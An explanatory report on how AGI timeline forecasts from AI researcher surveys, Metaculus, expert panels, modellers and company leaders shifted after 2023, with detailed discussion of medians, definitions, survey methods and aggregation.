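# Who changed their AGI forecasts after 2023: researchers, forecasters, governments and company leaders

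## AGI forecasts, the groups that make them, and how to measure a change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, unlike a program that can do little besides play chess or translate text. Nobody has settled exactly what would count as AGI, and nobody knows when it will arrive, but people still forecast dates. Some of them run AI companies, some publish AI research, and some became known for forecasting elections and wars before they turned to AI.

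AGI forecasts from 2022 and 2023 gave widely different dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a conference in May 2023 that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", which would mean by 2033 (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). Three months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave "two or three years" on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but only for a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation.

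AI researchers expected a much longer wait. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) collected answers from 738 researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. The forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores volunteers' forecasts, fell in between, at 2040 as of November 2022 (Roser, 2023, *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*).

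The researchers' date was 26 years later than the last year in Hassabis's range, and the crowd's was seven years later. Those gaps have since shrunk for some groups but hardly at all for others. Subtracting the old dates from the new ones doesn't reliably measure a change of opinion, because a published date can move by years without anyone changing their mind and can stay the same even when people have changed theirs.

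### Who produces the dates

Most published dates come from six groups, and what they publish differs in kind.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveys AI researchers who publish at the main conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which received 2,778 responses.

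Metaculus updates its crowd estimate whenever members revise their forecasts. In early December 2026, its estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people.

Superforecasters (people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments) and expert panels answer repeated questionnaires, usually with written reasons. The largest current effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's median date for AGI was 2050 as of spring 2026.

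People who model AI progress calculate dates for particular milestones from trends, then adjust them by judgement. The best-known group, the AI Futures Project, started from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other starting points, AI revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

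Governments mostly produce assessments and scenarios, in which fast progress is one possibility among several. They seldom commit to a year.

Company leaders give a year or a range, typically in an interview or an essay. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic seems to be the only AI company with an official forecast. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected what it calls "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027.

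None of these groups is clearly the most trustworthy. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers most of them and finds a weakness in each. Researchers understand the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting. In 2022 they expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about AI, and some of their predictions about the growth of training compute had already proved wrong. Metaculus forecasters appear to be unusually keen on AI. Company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else does, but their need to raise money may bias their forecasts.

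Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups, and Todd's own, with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. This record counts in the leaders' favour, but accurate forecasts of next year's models are fairly weak evidence that their AGI forecasts are right.

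### Medians, most likely years and long tails

A median forecast is the year by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Someone with a median of 2040 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2040 as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2040.

There is more than one way to calculate a group's median forecast. The simplest is to sort everyone's 50% years and take the middle one. Grace and colleagues instead used three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, and fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. The result therefore reflects everyone's full range of uncertainty, including that of people who think AGI may be centuries away.

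The median differs from the mode, the single most likely year, whenever the distribution is lopsided. AGI forecasts nearly always are, because AGI cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 14% in 2027, 11% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. This one forecast has a mode of 2027 and a median of the end of 2030, when the five chances add up to 50%. The forecaster also thinks there is an 86% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027, even though it is the most likely year.

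Real forecast distributions have a long tail of late dates. After 1,499 people had forecast on it, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median in 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. The later quartile was more than twice as far from the median as the earlier one, and 1.7% of the probability fell after 2199.

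A few very late answers can raise the mean forecast by decades while the median stays the same, which is why nearly everyone reports medians. In the much older survey reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". The four groups of respondents had median 50% years between 2040 and 2050, but their means ranged from 2072 to 2097.

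Confusing the mode with the median has produced a false story about forecasters changing their minds. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027, the group's modal year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 at the time, and Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, had a median of 2031. When the group released a new model at the end of the year, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared its output with the earlier mode of 2027.

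The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the figures needed to compare each forecaster's median with his own earlier one. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years, to December 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, to January 2035. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new 2035 median would wrongly suggest that one of them had shifted by more than seven years.

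Tracking only a forecast's headline year can also miss a real change of belief. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing its scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the scenario's 2027 date because that year was still the mode "and because it would be annoying to change".

Executives rarely say which of these quantities they mean. Hassabis gave no probability with his "maybe within a decade", which could be a median, a hopeful guess or something like an outer limit. Subtracting an executive's date from an independent median therefore compares different kinds of quantities, and differences of a year or two in the result mean very little.

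### Why a date needs a definition

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". It gave no definition, even though Benaich grades the previous year's predictions in every edition. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that other forecasters write down their definitions first. Those definitions differ considerably in what they count as AGI.

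| Source and time of forecast | What has to exist | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2023 | A model that seems like a generally well-educated person for an hour or so | 2025 to 2026 |
| AI Impacts, summer 2022 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 |
| Redwood Research on Anthropic, March 2025 | Intellect at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
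| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | A system that passes a four-part test, which includes handling physical objects | April 2030 |

Amodei's "two or three years" and the researchers' 2059 are dates for different events, so the gap of more than three decades between them doesn't show how much they disagreed, though they surely did. Amodei was talking about a machine that can hold a conversation for an hour, which may not be able to do every task better than any worker, as the researchers' definition requires. He said in the same answer that "it depends on the thresholds", and that the points at which models take over most AI research or seriously change the economy might come at various later times.

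Even a careful definition of AGI can pick out the wrong systems. 80,000 Hours criticizes the Metaculus test as both too strict and too loose. The test requires robotic abilities, which lag behind other AI abilities, so an AI that could do most remote office jobs might still fail. It also doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could pass without being able to do those jobs. Roser says that definitions "differ very much" between studies, and that some describe a far more transformative system than the Metaculus question does.

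Differences in definition don't fully explain why forecasts disagree, however. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. That November, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance by 2040. Since both groups used the same definition, the gap looks like a difference of opinion.

### The gap, and who closes it

Suppose that the definitions are close enough to go on with. Let *I* be an independent median, from a person or body that publishes AGI forecasts and does not run a company building AGI, and let *E* be an executive date. The gap *G*, in years, is

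*G* = *I* − *E*

and so, between any two points in time,

change in *G* = change in *I* − change in *E*.

The gap is the independent date minus the executive date, so it narrows when the independent date moves earlier or the executive date moves later.

In this toy example, the independent dates resemble those from the researcher surveys, and the executive is invented. At the start, the independents' date *I* is 2060 and the executive's date *E* is 2028, so the gap is 32 years. Later, *I* is 2047 and *E* is 2030, so the gap is 17 years. The independents moved 13 years earlier and the executive moved two years later, so the gap changed by −13 − 2 = −15 years. The headline "experts and CEOs converge" would be true, but it would omit how far each side moved and in which direction.

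The change in the gap is harder to divide between the two sides when both move in the same direction. If the executive had gone from 2028 to 2026, the gap would have fallen from 32 years to 21, because the independents' move would have narrowed it by 13 years and the executive's would have widened it by two. If both had moved 13 years earlier, the gap would have stayed the same even though both forecasts had changed a lot. So a report needs to give each side's movement separately, alongside the gap.

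Executives often give ranges, so the formula's *E* depends on which end is used. If "a few" means three, Hassabis's 2023 remark covers 2026 to 2033, so the choice changes *G* by seven years. The only remedy is to use the same end every time. *I* also depends on whose median is used, and in late 2022 the researchers' median and the Metaculus crowd's were almost 20 years apart.

The gap can also shrink simply because a predicted date passes. An executive who promised AGI by 2026 and doesn't have it in 2027 must name a later year or change the definition. Naming a later year raises *E* and narrows the gap, but the executive has conceded only that the original date was missed, and the independents may not have changed their forecasts at all.

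### How a date moves when no belief has changed

One reason a forecast can change is a new definition or new wording. In the 2023 researcher survey, a question about all *tasks* gave 2047 and a question about all *occupations* gave 2116, although the two sound like much the same achievement. Grace and colleagues also asked each question in two formats. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The same milestone was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. They weighted the two formats equally, so a later survey that dropped one could report a large shift even if expert opinion had not changed.

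Individual forecasters also change the definitions they use. The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 onward as a single series, and explains what it contains. The 2018 entry comes from a question about parity between humans and machines, one from November 2020 concerns a "point of no return", and one from November 2023 concerns the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. These differences in wording could well explain a one-year change between two of the entries, but not the overall movement from about 2070 down to 2027 and then back up to 2030.

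Sometimes a difference in definitions cannot explain why a forecast changed. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress down by much (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder but has the earlier date. A looser definition cannot explain this, so the forecasters must have changed their minds.

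A survey's combined forecast can also change because different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. Müller and Bostrom put one question to four groups, and the median dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 among people who attended AGI conferences to 2050 among the most-cited AI authors. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected AI to outdo humans at every task 11 years sooner than the rest did. A 20-percentage-point rise in the share of such respondents could alone bring the combined date forward by roughly two years.

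A group's median forecast can change because its membership changed, even if nobody revised their forecast. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the expansion probably explains little of the shift they reported. The problem is harder to see on Metaculus, because forecasters come and go all the time and the published median does not separate newcomers from people who revised.

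The best way to measure a change is to survey the same people again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), did this in 2019 with respondents from the 2016 survey, apparently for the first time in AI forecasting, but could match only 49 people across the two rounds. They had also reworded the definition of human-level AI, and AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise limits its comparisons over time to participants who answered in both waves.

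The last cause is that many people give the number of years remaining, which falls as time passes even if the forecast year stays the same. A listener who hears only that number cannot tell whether the forecast has changed. Hassabis said "within a decade" in May 2023 and gave a range of five to 10 years in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The upper limit was 10 years both times, but it moved from 2033 to 2035. By May 2026 he was saying four years or even sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That sounds shorter than the "five" of a year earlier, but both mean about 2030. Compared with the "10", it is five years earlier, which is a real shift.

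In 2022, AI Impacts also compared years remaining when it wrote that the researchers' timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The figure had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. After some data cleaning, Grace and colleagues later put the 2022 forecast at 2060, which reduces the change to one year. Years remaining is still a sensible measure of how long people think they have to prepare, but the elapsed time has to be subtracted to show whether they changed their minds.

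Correcting for elapsed time often makes little difference. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus estimate fell from 50 years away to five over four years. Of that 45-year drop, four years are elapsed time and 41 are a change in the forecast date.

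## Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known change in AI researchers' forecasts appeared between the summer 2022 and October 2023 rounds of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Because the second round came before the end of 2023, this 13-year drop can't show whether researchers changed their minds after 2023. Later surveys have produced very few published results that can be compared with these dates.

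### From 20,000 invitations to one date

AI Impacts writes to every author who published at certain leading venues in the previous year and whose address it can find. For the 2022 survey, those venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which brought the number of invitations to around 20,000. About 15% of the people it contacted, 2,778 researchers, took part.

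AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's method, explains that the 2023 invitation email described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid mainly attracting people who worry about AI. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents, apparently about $50 each.

Each respondent sees a random part of the questionnaire. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts' term for machines being able to do every *task*. Another 774 answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), its term for machines being able to do every *occupation*. AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

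AI Impacts assigns each person at random to one of the two question formats. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw answers from 2023, including these on HLMI:

| Format | What AI Impacts asks | Median answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | How many years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
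| Fixed years | How likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

Respondents asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 40 years away. The format was assigned at random, so it must have caused nearly all of the difference. Grace and colleagues don't know which format produces more accurate forecasts.

Two numbers determine the gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three answers, one for its shape and one for its scale. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance, on that curve, that HLMI exists within *t* years. For someone who gave the typical answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a computer looks for the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

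(0.1 − *F*(5))² + (0.5 − *F*(20))² + (0.9 − *F*(50))²

In this case a gamma curve can pass close to all three points. Often it can't, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can match only two points exactly. Adamczewski found that the worst fits match two of the answers and miss the third badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

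The published date is the year in which the average of all *n* respondents' curves, *A*(*t*), reaches 0.5:

*A*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

Averaging respondents' years directly would be misleading because some gave enormous numbers. The mean answer to the 50% question about HLMI was 1,310 years, although the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, since someone who expects HLMI in a million years contributes a probability of zero to the average for 2047.

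### Thirteen years in fourteen months

AI Impacts has published dates for three rounds.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Years remaining | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | about 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | about 23 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved in the first six years. A separate 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* also gave 2060, though with a reworded definition. After those six years, the date moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. The expected wait for HLMI shrank by about 14 years, from 37 to 23. A little over one year of that is the time that passed between the surveys, and the rest is a change in the forecast.

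ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, and two open letters about AI safety got a lot of publicity. Grace and colleagues list all of these among the events of an unusual year, and the events probably had some influence on the forecasts. But the two rounds didn't track the same people, so they can't show what changed anyone's mind.

The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13 years earlier, but both waits shrank by a bit more than a third. The wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, and the wait for HLMI from 37 to 23. Grace and colleagues tested the FAOL change among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format and found that chance would rarely produce so large a difference (*p* = 0.0052).

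Forecasts for narrower achievements changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry, and on average their dates moved only one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Most of the tasks were only about a decade away, so their dates had less room to move, but one year in ten is still a much smaller change than the one-third drop in the time until researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved just two years, from 2029 to 2027.

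So researchers in 2023 didn't think AI in general was 13 years ahead of schedule. They may have come to believe that once AI could do the listed tasks, the remaining ones would follow quickly. Or their answers about the distant future may be rough guesses that shift by a decade or more on fairly modest news. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the shift, because changing the question format alone can double the predicted wait.

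The much older poll in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* had already produced dates in the 2040s, though for a less demanding definition, so 2047 was not unusually early by historical standards. Respondents to that poll gave a 90% chance that AI would meet its definition by 2075.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still uses the move from 2060 to 2047 to illustrate how researchers' forecasts have changed, although the 2047 figure was by then two and a half years old.

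### Did opinion really change?

The longer invitation list could explain the whole change in the combined date, from 2060 to 2047, only if researchers from the new venues had very different expectations from those at the original two. If nobody from the original venues had changed their mind, and researchers from the new venues made up half of the 2023 sample, the newcomers would have had to expect HLMI in roughly 2034, 26 years earlier than colleagues doing much the same kind of work. Grace and colleagues found no such divide.

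The mix of question formats can't explain the shorter forecast either. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later answers put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the full sample in 2022.

The shift also appears in the raw answers, without fitting or averaging curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, gives the median raw answer for a 50% chance of FAOL as 100 years, or 2116. In Adamczewski's table for 2023, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format is 70 years, or 2093, which is 23 years earlier. This comparison spans seven years, so it can't isolate what happened after 2022.

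Non-response bias is harder to rule out, since 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part. A reader replying to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum summary of the 2023 results by AI Impacts lead Katja Grace, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. Either bias would probably make the published forecast too early.

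Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article also criticizes some of the questions for assuming that someone will build HLMI.

AI Impacts replies that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A later survey of AI researchers, 50% larger, had a 4% response rate. In the 2023 ESPAI, 95% of people who answered one question reached the last page.

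To test whether people worried about AI had skewed the results, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that worried respondents didn't skew the extinction figure, but weaker evidence that they didn't skew the forecast dates, because people can agree about the danger of AI and still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

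AI Impacts is less convincing when it argues that refusals connected with people's opinions would have had only a small effect on the results. It mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused for such reasons, though it doubts the share is so high. Ten percent of non-respondents would be around 1,700 people, more than half the number who answered. If most of them expected HLMI much later than the respondents did, their absence could have made the combined date years too early.

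AI Impacts has measured only one relevant bias, and it works in the opposite direction. People with a first degree from Asia, who expect HLMI 11 years sooner than others, were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond. Even if they made up half of those invited, correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast only about a year earlier.

Non-response casts more doubt on the 2047 date for HLMI than on the 13-year shift toward earlier forecasts. If similar people ignored the invitation in 2022 and 2023, their absence distorted both dates in much the same way, so most of the error cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. Non-response bias could have produced the whole shift only if it had grown enormously in 14 months.

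### Why researchers gave both 2047 and 2116

Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), they can presumably do every occupation too (full automation of labor, or FAOL). FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but researchers put it 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the chance of HLMI passes 50% in 2047, but the chance of FAOL is only 20% by 2051.

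AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the two questions went to different people, so the seven-decade gap between the answers doesn't mean any individual was inconsistent. But AI Impacts drew both groups at random from the same researchers, so the groups' beliefs shouldn't differ by that much.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, though they suggest several. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought that automating an occupation includes physical work but automating a task doesn't, or may have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption. The FAOL group also had to first estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.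 They most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56).

The warm-up questions seem a more likely cause than the instruction about disruption. The instruction could explain the 69-year gap only if a large share of researchers expected science to collapse. Imagining a specific surgeon or programmer could easily make full automation seem further away. AI Impacts could test this by asking some of the HLMI group the same warm-up questions.

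Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention HLMI, which has the earlier forecast date, far more often than FAOL. AI Impacts' own summaries have sometimes emphasized HLMI too. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) led with the HLMI figure and conceded that it was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

Adamczewski addresses this by combining the two questions into a single forecast. The reanalysis also replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

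| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The rerun gives 2110 for FAOL where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

Switching from the mean to the median changes the result, while the flexible curves make almost no difference. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 5%, 10% and 90% chance by 2040, for a mean of 35% and a median of 10%. For 2100 they say 20%, 95% and 98%, for a mean of 71% and a median of 95%. Taking the median therefore lowers the early probabilities and raises the late ones, so the forecast covers a shorter period. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or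 years.

Combining the questions is easier to defend because it stops people from quoting whichever date suits them. But if respondents thought the two questions were about different things, the combined date of 2073 doesn't forecast either of them.

The reanalysis also covers only the 2023 answers, so comparing its 2073 date with the old HLMI date of 2060 would wrongly suggest that researchers' forecasts had moved 13 years later. Answers to both questions used to calculate the 2073 figure had moved earlier since 2022, so a 2022 date calculated in the same way would almost certainly fall after 2073.

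Adamczewski would rather not publish a single year, because a single year hides how much researchers disagree. In the combined analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many put the chance close to 0% and many others close to 100%, with few in between. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

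### After October 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in December 2024, and the results could show whether researchers' forecasts kept changing. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts published them in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought".

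The word "sooner" in AI Impacts' announcement makes it likely that researchers' dates moved earlier again during 2024, but the shift could be one year or fifteen. The announcement gives no year for either HLMI or FAOL to compare with 2047 or 2116, and it isn't clear that "sooner" is relative to the 2023 round.

Those answers are also two years old, and Todd found that AI has since progressed faster than most experts expected. More recent forecasts come from the LEAP panel, whose experts aren't a sample of AI authors.

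In March 2025 the AAAI published the other large survey since 2023, which covered 475 researchers. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had no question about when AGI would arrive.

The question was about the method for reaching AGI, not the year, so the answers don't imply long timelines. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect that idea next year or next century. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time, since a company that trains a larger model with a new technique has both scaled up and changed its approach.

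In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, more than halving the growth in training data or the number of new algorithms. This is consistent with the AAAI result, because a researcher can believe that cheap computing drove most of the progress so far but that more of it won't be enough.

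## The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus volunteers have changed their AGI forecasts far more than AI researchers have. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast was roughly 2070, and in early December 2026 it was April 2030. About three-quarters of that 40-year change came before ChatGPT's release. Since early 2025, the volunteers have moved the date later by three years and then back to where it was.

### How 1,900 forecasts become one date

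Each forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability curve, or several overlapping curves, over future dates. Metaculus combines the latest forecast from each person into one curve and publishes its median, along with the dates by which the cumulative probability reaches 25% and 75%.

Newer forecasts count for more. Metaculus numbers them from 1 for the oldest to *N* for the newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight of

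*w*(*n*) ∝ *e*^√*n*

The weighting lets the published median respond quickly to news, but the weights rise so steeply that only about √*N* people have to make or revise a forecast to change it substantially. With 1,900 forecasts, √*N* is about 44, and the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. If 60 newcomers arrived after a big product launch, all certain that AGI would come before 2030, the median would fall before 2030, whatever the other 1,900 people thought.

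### The weak and strict questions

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers the easier milestone and dates from January 2020. Its author is presumably Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site. The stricter question, which most people mean by "the Metaculus AGI forecast", followed in August.

| Skill | Weak question | Strict question |
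|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each |
| Maths or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths, working from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
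| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

Both questions require a single system to have all four skills and be able to explain what it is doing, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* points out. Both dates are for the public announcement of such a system, so a company could have one earlier and keep it secret.

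Secondary pages often quote "the Metaculus date" without saying which question it comes from, so the dates quoted for early 2026 include both late 2027 and 2031 to 2033. The 2027 dates come from the weak question and the later ones from the strict question. *AGI Timelines*, a February 2026 newsletter, listed the two separately, with 2027 for the weak question and 2031 for the strict one.

The newsletter's date of 2031 is probably too early. 80,000 Hours gave 2033 for the same month, and a copy of the Metaculus page saved on 15 March by the reference site Longterm Wiki shows September 2032. The newsletter also misread the 25% date to mean that one in four forecasters expected AGI by then. The 25% is the probability in the combined forecast, which could result from every forecaster giving a 25% chance.

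### The dates since 2020

Several early readings come from posts written at the time, in the forum threads *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* and *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) and in the blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). Most later readings come from saved copies of Metaculus pages.

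The weak question:

| Date of reading | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
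| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 30 May 2027 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Anthony |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |

The strict question:

| Date of reading | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| Early spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
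| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* |
| November 2022 | 2040 | Roser |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

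In April 2022 the weak question's date fell by about nine years, most of it within a week. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* linked the drop to three releases: DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, DeepMind's demonstration that companies had been training their models inefficiently. It also warned against reading too much into the drop, since the date had already been 2033 at one point in 2020. Greg Colbourn, a commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, wondered whether the date had moved later in 2021 because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, then dropped because forecasters saw PaLM as its equivalent.

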